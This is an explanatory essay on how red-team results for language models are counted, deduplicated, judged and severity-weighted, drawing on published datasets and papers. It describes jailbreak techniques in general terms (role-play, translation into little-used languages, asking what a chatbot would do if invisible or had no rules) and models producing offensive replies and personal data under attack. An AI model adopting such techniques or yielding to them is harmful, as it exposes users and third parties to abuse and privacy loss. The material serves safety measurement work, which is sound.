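# Counting, deduplicating and severity-weighting the harms that AI red teams find

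## What a red team produces and what can be counted

Red teaming is the practice of deliberately attacking a system to find out how it fails. A language model is a program that writes text in reply to a request (the prompt), and its red teamers try to make it produce text that its developer wants it never to produce, such as abuse, other people's private data or help with a weapon. Developers do this before a release and often again afterwards. They publish some of the results in a *system card*, the document that reports a model's tests and risks at release.

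Red team results usually include a number. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 research papers on red teaming, 66 of which gave an attack success rate, roughly the share of attacks that worked. Other reports give the number of failures found or attacks tried. Sometimes these numbers measure how unsafe the model is, but they can also mostly reflect how long people looked for failures or how loosely they defined them.

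### Who attacks, and what an attempt looks like

The attackers may be crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, or specialists, or other programs. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) collected 228 exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. The human testers ranged from lay people to licensed professionals and security practitioners, and they worked for between thirty minutes and two weeks. Their instructions also varied widely. Some were as open as "make the AI behave badly", which comes from the work behind the dataset that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released in 2022. Others listed harms with criteria for each.

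Red teams need specialists when a lay person could not tell a dangerous answer from one that only sounds confident. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI has brought in outside experts since it launched its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. For the o1 models, scientists tested how well the models could develop protocols for biological experiments. Microsoft's red team has also needed specialists. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that a language model can score a reply for hate speech well enough but is less reliable on medicine, cybersecurity or weapons.

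An automated attacker is often a second language model. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes one that works much as a person would, sending a prompt, observing the reply and trying again with a changed prompt. OpenAI trained it by rewarding it for causing valid failures, and rewarded the models under attack for resisting and finishing their original task. Teams also combine manual and automated methods, with people writing a first set of prompts and a program generating more from them.

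The unit of work is the *attempt*, whoever does the attacking. An attempt is one conversation or prompt in which a red teamer tries to make the system misbehave, whether or not it works. It has a *goal*, the harmful thing the red teamer asks for, and a *technique*, a way of asking meant to get past the system's refusals. A technique that makes a model do what its safeguards exist to prevent is a *jailbreak*, and a jailbreak is *universal* if it works across a wide range of goals. Some attempts involve no trick. Microsoft's team, for example, also plays ordinary users, such as someone in distress. Bullwinkel and colleagues think it is probably worse for a harmless user to get harmful content by accident than for an attacker to extract the same content.

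What remains afterwards is a log. Ahmad and colleagues list what OpenAI's red teamers commonly record:

- the prompt and the response, or the whole conversation
- a *harm category*, which is a label for the kind of harm, such as hate speech or weapons advice
- the *severity*, meaning how bad the failure is on a stated scale
- notes on how the red teamer arrived at that rating.

Microsoft's scheme also records the person the red teamer was imitating, the steps that reproduce the attack, the weakness that allowed it and the downstream impact. The weakness is easy to leave out but worth recording, because two findings that share a weakness may need only one fix.

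A *judge*, which may be a person, a rule or a model, must also decide whether each attempt succeeded. A response that the judge marks as harmful is a *flagged output*. If somebody checks it and confirms a real failure, it becomes a *verified finding*.

Wan and colleagues describe a model that, when asked for fake news, wrote an obviously joking headline about a Tesla that runs on pizza and noted that it was false. A rule that checks only for refusal phrases counts this as a successful attack, while a human reader may decide that the headline could not plausibly harm anyone. When the researchers ran eight judges on identical outputs from one attack on two models, the success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%.

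### Five counts from one log

In this invented example, a bookshop runs an assistant that must not give away the endings of two detective novels, one set in a lighthouse and one in an orchard. A red teamer tries to learn the culprit in each, first with a plain request, then with role-play, then with a request in another language. The judge is a simple rule that flags any reply in which the assistant names a culprit. A colleague who has read both books checks the flags.

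| Attempt | Goal | Technique | Reply | Judge | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lighthouse | Plain request | Refusal | No flag | |
| 2 | Lighthouse | Role-play | Right culprit | Flag | Real failure |
| 3 | Lighthouse | Role-play, reworded | Right culprit | Flag | Real failure |
| 4 | Lighthouse | Other language | Right culprit | Flag | Real failure |
| 5 | Lighthouse | Other language | Refusal | No flag | |
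| 6 | Orchard | Plain request | Refusal | No flag | |
| 7 | Orchard | Role-play | Right culprit | Flag | Real failure |
| 8 | Orchard | Role-play, reworded | Wrong culprit | Flag | False alarm |
| 9 | Orchard | Other language | Refusal | No flag | |
| 10 | Orchard | Other language | Refusal | No flag | |

There are ten attempts and five flagged outputs. The flag on attempt 8 was a false positive because the assistant named an innocent character and spoiled nothing, so there are four verified findings. Attempts 2 and 3 used the same technique for the same goal, so three distinct technique-goal pairs worked: role-play on the lighthouse novel, role-play on the orchard novel, and the other language on the lighthouse novel.

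The fifth count is of *distinct failures*, which are groups of verified findings that the team treats as one under a stated rule for what counts as the same. If the team merges findings that share a technique, the shop has two distinct failures, role-play and the other language. If it merges findings that share a goal, the shop also has two, but they are grouped differently, one for each novel. If it merges only findings that share both technique and goal, the shop has three. So the owner could truthfully report ten, five, four, three or two, and a reader who saw only the number couldn't tell how it was counted.

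### Attempts or goals

The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts, or of goals, that the judge counts as successful. Which of the two it is makes a large difference. Taking the colleague who checked the flags as the judge, the red teamer in the bookshop succeeded in four attempts out of ten, or 40%. She also reached both of her goals at least once, which is 100%. (With the simple rule as judge, the share of attempts would be 50%.)

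Researchers do not agree on which share the name refers to. Wan and colleagues define it over attempts, and *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) similarly divides the number of violating responses under attack by the number of responses evaluated. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call the name itself misleading, because what such rates reflect is the fraction of goals that attackers reach. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write this second version as a formula, which in slightly simpler notation is

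ASR = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

where n is the number of goals, and sᵢ is 1 if the judge passes at least one of up to K responses to goal i, and 0 otherwise. K is easy to overlook. A larger K can only help the attacker, even when the technique gets no better: a 1% chance per attempt becomes about 60% over 90 independent attempts.

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) separates three measures that go by the same name: the average success rate over several attempts at each goal, the share of goals achieved in at least one of N attempts, and the share achieved by at least one of several variants of the attack. For the bookshop, the average is 40% and the other two are 100%, if the three ways of asking count as the variants. The average over goals equals the share of all attempts that succeeded only because the red teamer made five attempts at each novel. If she had made more attempts at the lighthouse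 novel, where she was doing well, the share of successful attempts would probably have risen even if the assistant hadn't changed.

OpenAI's report on its automated attacker, GPT‑Red, gives both kinds of rate. GPT‑Red found a successful attack against GPT‑5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red teamers. A scenario is closer to a goal than to an attempt. Elsewhere OpenAI averages success over all of GPT‑Red's attempts, and it says that a later model, GPT‑5.6 Sol, failed on 0.05% of one class of GPT‑Red's attacks. OpenAI trained the later model against this attacker, so it should have improved a good deal. But it would be a mistake to measure that improvement by comparing the 84% with the 0.05%, because they have different denominators and come from different kinds of attack.

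A success rate also needs a baseline for comparison. The MLCommons benchmark pairs each success rate with the share of unmodified prompts that already produce a violating response. In the bookshop example, the plain requests are the baseline, and neither worked, so the jailbreaks did make a difference. If both had worked, the owner couldn't tell from a 100% success rate for role-play whether role-play had any effect.

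### What the count is for

A raw count of findings misleads for three reasons. Repeats inflate it, since one weakness can turn up under fifty wordings. It gives trivial and grave failures equal weight. It also grows with *effort*, meaning the hours, attempts, people or money a team puts into searching, so a team can make its own model look worse by searching more thoroughly.

Suppose the orchard novel came out last week and the lighthouse novel fifty years ago. The owner would probably rate the orchard spoiler as more severe. If she then wants a total that reflects severity, she has to give each band of her severity scale a number, the *severity weight*, and add up the findings' weights instead of counting the findings. The lighthouse ending is in any encyclopedia, so a jailbreak that extracts it brings almost no *capability gain*, which is how much more a jailbreak lets an attacker do than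 the tools already available.

How much this matters depends on how the count will be used. A developer who wants a repair list needs distinct failures, preferably grouped by what has to change. Red teamers who tested DALL-E, for instance, found a category of inputs that got past the defences against sexual content, and OpenAI strengthened those defences before deploying the system. The number of individual prompts they had collected hardly mattered. The length of the search also matters little for a repair list, because a failure needs fixing however long it took to find. Microsoft worked this way on its Phi-3 models, alternating rounds of red teaming with rounds of repair.

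Two success rates can be used to compare models only if they estimate the same quantity and both measure it well. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of drug trials, where it would be wrong to compare three-year survival on one treatment with two-year survival on another. Ordinary red teaming is not designed to meet these conditions. A benchmark gives every model the same prompts, whereas a red team, as Bullwinkel and colleagues describe it, tailors its attacks to the application and looks for kinds of harm that no benchmark yet covers. Red teaming is therefore better than benchmarking for discovering harms but worse for ranking models.

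Two exercises with equal hours may still not be comparable if their instructions differ. Feffer and colleagues tested 45 versions of the instructions on the same automated attacker, in 22,500 attacks on five models. Success rates were higher when the instructions included examples and lower when they defined the harm. The red teamers were simulated, so the size of the effect may not carry over to people, but the results suggest that a published success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the instructions used.

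For a release decision, the developer mainly wants to know whether any remaining failure is serious enough to stop the release. One verified finding can settle that, however low the overall failure rate. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this use of red teaming to an existence proof, because the example shows that the behaviour can happen but not how often. Finding no failures is much weaker evidence that the model is safe, since the search may have been too short. Ahmad and colleagues add that a finding from one point in time may no longer hold once the developer has updated the system. They treat red teaming as one input to a risk assessment, alongside benchmarks and third-party assessments.

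### Two assistants

Now take two invented assistants, A and B, each with its own red team.

| | Hours | Attempts | Flagged outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 100 | 1,000 | 60 |
| Assistant B | 25 | 250 | 20 |

A looks three times as unsafe as B by the number of flagged outputs, but B looks less safe by the share of attempts that produced one, at 8% against 6%. Both teams made ten attempts an hour, so B also looks worse if we divide by hours instead of attempts.

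Neither answer deserves much confidence yet, because nobody has checked the 80 flagged outputs, merged the repeats or rated their severity. B's 20 could all be versions of one mild failure, or they could include the only severe failure in either log. It is also unclear what A's team gained from its extra 75 hours, or what B's team would have found with the same time.

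## Harm categories and counts in the early datasets and system cards

The totals and breakdowns that red teams publish today have precedents in a few datasets and system cards from 2020 to 2023. Developers have long since replaced the chatbots involved, so those chatbots' failure rates are not a fair basis for judging current assistants. But the dataset builders had to decide what to count and how to label it, and anyone sorting the 80 flagged outputs of assistants A and B would face the same decisions.

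### Offensive replies, 2020 to 2022

The oldest of these datasets, Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, is about rude chatbots. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) asked crowdworkers to chat naturally with a bot while trying to goad it into an unsafe reply. The conversations ran to 14 turns. After each bot reply, the worker marked it as safe or unsafe, and three other people later checked the labels. The dataset has 5,784 conversations containing 78,874 messages.

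About 40% of the messages are offensive, but humans wrote about two thirds of those, often to provoke the bot. About a quarter of the bots' replies were offensive, and 4,581 of the conversations (79%) had at least one offensive bot reply. Each figure on its own would give a reader a different idea of how badly the bots behaved.

Xu and colleagues also sorted the offensive language into hate speech, personal attacks, profanity and "other offensiveness". But their published breakdown covers the human messages, so it describes how people attacked the bots rather than how the bots failed. For the bots' replies, workers guessed how much of the population would find a reply unsafe, choosing between almost nobody, under 10%, under half and more than half. This scale measures how many people would object rather than how severe the harm is, and a remark can seriously harm a small group while most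 people see nothing wrong with it. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that relying on agreement between raters may miss offence to minorities.

The share of offensive replies ranged from about 10% for the best-protected bot to almost 90% for one the researchers had set to be hostile. Xu and colleagues caution against ranking the bots by these shares, because the crowdworkers' skill and experience varied during data collection. For a fairer comparison, they took 180 of the conversations, cut them short and had each model write the next reply. Raters found 55% of the standard bot's replies acceptable, and 94.4% when the same bot had a filter trained on the new data.

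*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used the labels from this dataset to train a classifier for a much larger, automated search. The classifier judged the answers of a chatbot that ran on Gopher, a language model from DeepMind. Gopher also served as the attacker and wrote half a million questions for the chatbot. The classifier flagged 18,444 of the answers (3.7%) as offensive. Perez and colleagues warn that classifiers of harmful text are often inaccurate or biased, and that when false positives are common, flagged answers should only be treated as candidates for people or other classifiers to check.

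To make sense of 18,444 failures, the researchers converted each question into a list of numbers based on its words and used a program to sort the questions into 100 clusters. Questions in one cluster asked what the chatbot would do if there were no rules or consequences, and the chatbot went along with the premise. Questions in another asked about its most embarrassing moments and got vulgar answers. The clusters helped show why the chatbot failed, but the researchers chose how many there would be, so the number of clusters isn't a count of distinct failures.

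They also listed the 100 phrases most likely to appear in an offensive reply. Of these, 37 never occur in the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue set, which suggests the automated attacker found failures people had missed. One phrase led to a joke about dyslexic people that appears 546 times in Gopher's training text. A developer could stop the chatbot repeating the joke, however many flagged replies contained it, by deleting those copies before training the next version.

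Perez and colleagues then trained the attacker to elicit offensive replies. The most aggressive version succeeded more than 40% of the time, which was more than ten times the untrained attacker's rate. But 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", because it had learned that asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible works well. It was probably worse than the untrained attacker at finding the chatbot's other problems.

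The same paper has an unusually clear example of how a count shrinks as the criteria for counting get stricter. The researchers generated 100,000 questions asking the chatbot for a phone number and ran similar tests for email addresses, home addresses and Social Security numbers. A program searched the replies for anything in the right format.

| Kind of detail | Replies containing one | Different values | Values also in the training data |
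|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number | 3,206 | 2,790 | 479 |
| Email address | 11,683 | 5,696 | 749 |
| Social Security number | 1,006 | 825 | 32 |

Of the 32 Social Security numbers that the chatbot could have memorised, 31 appear to be fakes such as 123-45-6789. The 1,006 replies that contained what looked like private data therefore yielded one number that may belong to a real person. The only match in the home address test was "1234 main street". Memorisation is not the only concern with phone numbers, since the chatbot also gave out real helpline numbers in the wrong context, for instance as its own. This burdens the helpline even though its number is public.

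Perez and colleagues also tested whether the chatbot was biased against particular groups of people. They had a model write 10,000 names for groups, put the names into generated question templates and compared how often the chatbot was offensive about each group. It was offensive about some groups much more often than others. No single reply shows this kind of bias, so a log that records one finding per bad reply would not capture it.

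### Anthropic's 38,961 attempts

Anthropic released the best-documented early dataset with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). It contains 38,961 red-team attempts by 324 crowdworkers in the United States, collected between November 2021 and June 2022. Each worker briefly described the planned attack, then talked to an assistant, usually for one to four turns. At each turn the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end the worker rated the attempt's success from 0 to 4.

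Showing two replies gave attackers twice as many chances to catch a failure, so the success rate is probably higher than it would be in a chat with one reply per turn. It also produced pairs of replies in which a person had marked one as worse. Anthropic used these pairs to train a *preference model*, which scores how harmless a reply is, and then used that model to build safer assistants.

The twelve assistants came in three sizes and four types. The plain type was a language model with one example conversation to imitate. The prompted type had 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. The rejection sampling type wrote 16 replies and showed the two that a preference model scored as least harmful. Anthropic trained the last type with reinforcement learning to write replies that the preference model scores well.

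| Size (billions of parameters) | Plain | Prompted | Rejection sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | 1,151 | 2,044 | 1,445 | 2,498 |
| 13 | 2,587 | 2,174 | 1,263 | 2,292 |
| 52 | 1,414 | 17,739 | 1,273 | 3,081 |

The largest prompted assistant received 17,739 attempts, or 46% of the total, because Anthropic needed its replies to train the preference model, not because it was especially dangerous. Any total for the whole dataset therefore reflects that assistant more than any other.

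The headline number is also a count of attempts, not harms. Workers reported success in about 35% of them, or roughly 13,600, but that figure depends on which ratings on the scale from 0 to 4 count as success. *Risk and Response in Large Language Models* (Harandizadeh, Salinas and Morstatter, 2024), a later analysis of the same data, gives the number of attempts at each rating. About 34% have a 3 or a 4, which is close to Ganguli and colleagues' figure. Harandizadeh and colleagues count only a 4 as success, which leaves 8,934 attempts, or 23%. About 42% of attempts got a 0.

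About 50 of the workers produced about 80% of the attempts, more than 600 each, while the others averaged fewer than 30. The prolific workers' habits and favourite subjects must therefore have had a large influence on which harms look common. Ganguli and colleagues checked whether differences in skill between workers could explain their comparison of the assistants, and found that the main results held. But that check concerns how hard each assistant was to break, so it doesn't show that the mix of harms is representative of what a wider group of people would have tried.

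The pay encouraged repetition. Of the 324 workers, the 307 who came from Mechanical Turk earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for every five conversations, so faster workers earned more. Some used a template that asked for a term starting with a given letter that insults a given group. With 20 groups and 26 letters, this template would produce 520 attempts with little thought, each a separate entry in the dataset. Ganguli and colleagues describe many of these attacks as redundant.

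Ganguli and colleagues found a cluster of 916 attempts to obtain personal data such as addresses and identity numbers. Some of the addresses the assistant supplied turned out not to exist. The researchers couldn't easily verify the Social Security and driving licence numbers, so they removed possible personal data from the public release as a precaution. The 916 is therefore a count of attempts, and the number of people whose privacy the assistant actually violated is unknown and could be very small.

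Even the comparison between assistants depended on the measure. Ganguli and colleagues used the preference model to score every reply and kept the worst score in each conversation. By this measure, the assistants trained with reinforcement learning became harder to attack as they got larger, but the workers' ratings showed no clear trend with size. The rejection sampling assistants were hard to break by both measures. However, the researchers thought that these assistants tended to be harmless by being evasive, and an assistant that avoids answering can have a very low failure count without being very useful.

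### How well the raters agreed

Because the workers rated their own attempts, Ganguli and colleagues had three other people rate each attempt in a sample on the same scale from 0 to 4. The sample contained 500 attempts against the largest prompted assistant and 500 against the largest assistant trained with reinforcement learning.

They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for the fact that people will sometimes agree by luck. The formula is

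κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where Pₒ is the share of pairs of ratings that agree and Pₑ is the share that would agree by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. (Ganguli and colleagues describe the lower end of the scale as minus infinity, which might lead a reader to think that anything above 0 is good. It isn't.)

On the full scale, kappa was 0.32 for the attacker and the three reviewers together. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to a yes for 3 or 4 and a no for anything lower, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker. This suggests that attackers see their own attempts a little differently from outsiders. Xu and colleagues also found limited agreement. On a related measure, their raters reached 0.41 when labelling types of offensive language and 0.53 when they only had to say whether a message was offensive.

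Suppose that two raters each call 35% of attempts successful. If they did this at random, they would both say yes about 12% of the time and both say no about 42% of the time, so they would agree on nearly 55% of attempts by chance. A kappa of 0.49 would then mean that they agree on about 77% of attempts and disagree on almost one in four about whether the attack worked.

Some of these disagreements cancel out in a large total, so the overall figure of 35% may be more reliable than the label on any one attempt. They matter more in a category with only ten or twenty attempts, where different reviewers could easily halve or double the number of successes. They also matter more where judging the answer takes specialist knowledge, as with the requests for bomb-making and drug recipes that Ganguli and colleagues mention.

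### Twenty tags, and what they left out

The same reviewers labelled each of the 1,000 attempts with up to two harm tags from a list of 20. Ganguli and colleagues had compiled the list from published taxonomies, internet companies' content rules, and their own reading of the 100 most harmful conversations.

The five commonest tags were:

- discrimination and injustice
- hate speech and offensive language
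- violence and incitement
- non-violent unethical behaviour, such as lying and cheating
- bullying and harassment.

Attacks tagged as non-violent unethical behaviour succeeded more often than those with the other four common tags, perhaps because they were subtler. The less common tags included child abuse, self-harm, terrorism and organised crime, and animal abuse.

The ranking shows what attackers in the sample tried most often. The tags describe the attacker's aim, so an attempt can count under violence even if the assistant refused. Judging whether the assistant was especially bad at resisting a type of attack requires the success rate within that tag. The sample is also only about 3% of the dataset and covers two of the twelve assistants. The instructions had asked workers to get the assistant to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things", so it is unsurprising that offensive language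 came near the top.

The tag "Other" was also common. Ganguli and colleagues take this as a sign that any fixed list is likely to be incomplete, and they already knew of attacks that their data lacked. The assistants' training data included Python code, yet no worker tried to get them to write malicious code. In their own informal tests, the researchers had also found that asking the assistant trained with reinforcement learning to play a malevolent character could lead it to produce harmful output, but the released data contain no such attacks. The workers had a short list of example topics and otherwise relied on their own ideas, so the data are limited to attacks they thought to try.

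### Sorting the same attempts again

Two years later Harandizadeh and colleagues sorted the entire dataset by a different method, so we can see how much the categories depend on who does the sorting. They found human tags on only 742 of the 38,961 transcripts, or 1.9%. (The paper gives about 0.02%, probably because they forgot to convert 0.019 into a percentage.) They therefore used a program that grouped transcripts with similar wording into 38 topics.

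They then matched each topic by hand to a tag, and each tag to a category in Do-Not-Answer, a set of 939 prompts that a responsible model should decline. Its taxonomy has five top-level categories, with finer ones below them. For example, a topic whose typical words were "drugs" and "cocaine" was matched to the tag for making and smuggling drugs, then to "illegal drugs and substances", and finally to "malicious uses".

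The table below combines their figures. The last two columns count only attempts that the attacker rated 4.

| Category | Topics | Attempts | Rated 4 | Share rated 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious uses | 20 | 12,397 | 3,498 | 28% |
| Discrimination, toxicity and hate | 12 | 9,907 | 2,128 | 21% |
| Information hazards | 1 | 1,713 | 309 | 18% |
| Misinformation, and harms from treating the chatbot as a person | 5 | 3,579 | 442 | 12% |
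| No topic | – | 11,365 | 2,557 | 22% |

The bottom row may be the most important. The program couldn't place 29% of the transcripts in any topic, and attackers gave these the top rating of 4 about as often as they did the rest. Leaving them out drops 2,557 of the 8,934 attempts rated 4. The "Other" tag creates the same difficulty on a smaller scale.

Harandizadeh and colleagues checked their categories against the human tags. Agreement was good for malicious uses, discrimination and information hazards, but poor for misinformation and for harms from treating the chatbot as a person. They dropped those two categories from the rest of their analysis, and say they can't tell whether the crowdworkers had tagged them carelessly or the program had sorted them badly.

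All 1,713 information hazards are requests for personal data. That is almost twice the 916 that Ganguli and colleagues had found in the same dataset. The two teams differed in how they represented the transcripts and drew cluster boundaries, and neither count is obviously right. Anyone who quotes either as the number of privacy attacks in the data should say whose clusters they used.

The malicious-use topics add up to the published total of 12,397 only if they include two that the paper's matching tables place in other categories, suicide (311 transcripts) and abortion (239). Without them, the total is 11,847. The difference matters little here, but it shows how easily a few hundred cases can move between categories unnoticed, since a reader who saw only the totals couldn't check.

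The paper's main finding is that the preference model scored successful requests for personal data as less harmful than successful attacks of the other two kinds. This affects counts because preference models and similar classifiers are often used to judge replies. A team that used one cut-off score for all harms would flag a smaller share of the privacy failures than of the hateful replies, so the privacy category would look safer than it is, even if people had attacked it just as often.

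Privacy harms are also hard to count because a model may give a safe response only because it lacks the information requested. When Harandizadeh and colleagues gave GPT-4 the information hazard prompts from Do-Not-Answer in September 2023, it refused about 21% of them and answered 77% by saying that it didn't know. Their scheme counts both as safe, so the combined total hides how many safe responses were due to missing information. A refusal shows that the model's safeguards worked, but a model that doesn't have someone's passport number might have given it if it did.

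### The early system cards

The system cards of the same period relied more on chosen experts. OpenAI picked specialists in particular areas to red team DALL-E 2, while Ganguli and colleagues didn't know what their crowdworkers were experts in. Ganguli and colleagues report that both efforts found some of the same kinds of harm. The DALL-E 2 categories included bias and representation; harassment, bullying and exploitation; false or misleading information; and copyright and trademarks. Anthropic's data don't cover the last category, which mattered for DALL-E 2 because it could draw a company's logo. Crowdworkers trying to make a chatbot say obnoxious things had little reason to think of it.

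OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022) reports that early users had made over 3 million images. These users were helping OpenAI learn about the system's limits, so the figure gives some idea of how much exposure the system had had. It doesn't measure the scale of a test, because most of the images were presumably harmless and not part of any attack. Dividing a red team's findings by it would produce a meaninglessly low failure rate. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) covers work by outside experts and separate evaluations of the main risks.

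### How the choice of categories changes a count

A team can list harms in advance and have red teamers work through them, which Ganguli and colleagues call top-down, or let red teamers attack freely and sort the results afterwards, which they call bottom-up. They worked bottom-up and came to think that a combination might be best. A list made in advance ensures that someone tests for each harm on it, but it leaves out any harm the team didn't think of. Sorting afterwards can reveal harms that nobody had listed, but only if a red teamer happened to try them.

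Perez and colleagues had a model generate the groups for their bias test because they expected any list written by hand to leave some out, especially groups with few members among the developers. White men were among the groups the chatbot discussed most offensively, and someone listing vulnerable minorities would probably have omitted them. But the generated list also included gnomes and people who like brunch, and Perez and colleagues recommend that a person review any bias found this way.

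The width of the categories can change which harm appears largest. Among Harandizadeh and colleagues' 38 topics, racist language has the most attempts, with 3,484, followed by theft with 3,135. When the same attempts are grouped at the top level of the taxonomy, the order reverses, and malicious uses lead discrimination by about 2,500. Malicious uses combine 20 topics and discrimination combines 12. Information hazards contain only one, which makes privacy look like a minor concern next to the other two, although personal data ranks fifth among the 38 topics.

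Wide categories also combine very different harms. "Malicious uses" includes 838 attempts about bombs and 313 about pranks. A developer who reduced that category's count by 300 might have made the assistant much safer, or might only have stopped it from helping with pranks. "Discrimination, toxicity and hate" includes 2,877 attempts to get sexual content, more than a quarter of the category, although its name doesn't suggest this.

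Narrow categories avoid this, but each contains fewer cases, and the boundaries between them are harder to apply consistently. They can also hide rare harms. Harandizadeh and colleagues set their program to ignore any cluster smaller than 150 transcripts, and the smallest topic it found has 152. None of the 38 topics is about child abuse, although that was one of the tags in the earlier study. Those attempts presumably ended up under other topics or among the transcripts without one. Missing a minor harm this way hardly matters, but a developer would want to hear about child abuse after a single case.

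Some findings fit more than one category. A request for racist insults to use on a colleague could reasonably be tagged as discrimination, hate speech and bullying. Suppose ten findings are hate speech and four of them are also bullying. Counting each finding in full under every label gives ten cases of hate speech and four of bullying, and a reader who adds them up gets 14 failures instead of ten. Splitting the four findings equally between the two labels gives eight and two, which adds up correctly but understates both categories. Keeping only one label per finding, as Harandizadeh and colleagues did when they used the first tag to check their sorting, also gives the right total, but the breakdown depends on which label somebody happened to write first. I think the clearest option is usually to count each finding in full under each of its labels and print the number of separate findings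 next to the breakdown.

Finally, a category can be empty because the assistant resists that kind of attack or because nobody tried it. Any table of Anthropic's findings would have shown zero for malicious code because no crowdworker had asked for any, but it would also have shown zero if a hundred programmers had tried and failed. Readers can tell these cases apart only if the table also gives the number of attempts in each category, preferably noting whether the people who made them knew enough about the subject to succeed.

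## Checking that a reported failure is real

The red teams of assistants A and B flagged 80 outputs in total. Before counting one as a verified finding, someone should check that the model produced it, that it is harmful in substance and not just in tone, and that repeating the attempt produces it again. Checking in that order makes sense because looking up a log entry takes a minute, while repeating an attempt properly can take hundreds of runs.

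### Did the model produce the output?

A reported output may be invented, cut short, or produced by a different set-up from the one under test. The simplest protection is a log that the red teamer can't edit. At a public red-teaming event in 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking convention in Las Vegas, participants attacked OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the organisers recorded every prompt and reply, which stopped participants from showing only the runs that failed. Spot checks still found several reports whose arguments didn't match their own data.

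The event tested a procedure from Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee's *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024). The developer first checks that the submitted prompts and outputs support the report, then asks whether the behaviour is in scope and violates the model's stated intent. The developer can also reject a report because its samples are biased. A red teamer who disagrees can appeal to a panel, which may ask the developer for data to justify the rejection.

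Even a genuine output can mislead if the report shows only part of it. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, looked into an earlier claim that translating requests into a little-used language worked 43% of the time on GPT-4. The evidence included a truncated reply that seemed to be the start of bomb-making instructions. They repeated the attack and found that the full replies were mostly vacuous or incoherent and contained nothing an attacker could use.

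It also matters which system produced the output, because a chatbot is often several programs working together. OLMo ran alongside a filter called WildGuard. While processing reports, the judges discovered that when the filter caught a harmful reply, it prompted OLMo again with added instructions to refuse, instead of substituting a fixed refusal. This made the system easier to jailbreak than they had expected. The failures were real, but some might not occur with a stricter filter, so a log should include the filter and its settings as well as the model's name.

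### Is it harmful in substance?

Many automatic judges only look for signs that the model didn't refuse. Souly and colleagues tested how much this inflates results. They ran 17 jailbreaks on four models and paid five people to rate the replies, treating the median rating as correct. They also scored the 1,361 rated replies with automatic judges. Some of these judges compared with the human ratings as follows, on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully jailbroken).

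| Judge | Average score minus human score | Correlation with human ranking of jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 asked how harmful the reply is | +0.21 | 0.16 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT | +0.01 | 0.85 |

Searching for refusal phrases overestimated success by almost half the scale. It also tended to rank the jailbreaks in the wrong order, so a researcher using it to find the most dangerous ones would often have chosen the wrong ones. StrongREJECT, the researchers' own judge, did better because it also scores how specific and convincing a reply is.

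"A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks" suggests that scores are inflated because jailbreaks often make a model less capable. To test this, the researchers applied 37 jailbreaks to a model without safety training, which would have answered anyway. The jailbreaks that best overcame refusals in other models tended to make this model's answers worse. The researchers found the same pattern when they applied the jailbreaks to harmless multiple-choice questions and gave these to GPT-4o. A jailbreak can therefore have a high success rate by the refusal test and still be of little use to an attacker.

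These experiments used models that developers have since replaced, so current models may not make exactly the same errors. The raters were hired labellers rather than subject experts. That was probably good enough here, because the researchers had chosen questions that anyone with internet access could answer well within an hour, but checking a plausible but subtly wrong laboratory protocol would need more expertise.

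A detailed, useful reply can also be harmless if the request was innocent. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from another study and found that one asked how adult websites' paid subscriptions work. They judged that answering the ten prompts about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven, and be clearly allowed in two. Counting every compliant reply as a harm would therefore have overcounted harms on this set, even if compliance had been judged perfectly.

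Sometimes the text alone isn't enough to tell whether a reported failure is real. The judges at the 2024 event found that whether a reply was harmful could depend on what the user intended to do with it, and that some content is taboo in one culture and celebrated in another. They consulted legal experts on some reports and had to look up whether a chemical formula described a dangerous substance. People who check flags will also disagree with each other, as the low rater agreement in Anthropic's 2022 dataset showed.

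### What share of flags are true?

Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, describe a red-teaming program that reported a large number of successful jailbreaks. When they read the outputs, they found that most were refusals that the judge had flagged because they quoted the harmful phrase. They point out that we should expect mostly false positives from an error-prone judge when real successes are rare.

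Three quantities determine the result:

- *p* is the share of attempts that really succeed.
- *s* is the judge's *sensitivity*, the share of real successes that it flags.
- *f* is its *false-positive rate*, the share of unsuccessful attempts that it flags anyway.

Real successes that the judge flags make up p × s of all attempts. Unsuccessful attempts make up 1 − p, and the judge wrongly flags a fraction f of them. The share of flags that are true is therefore

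share true = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

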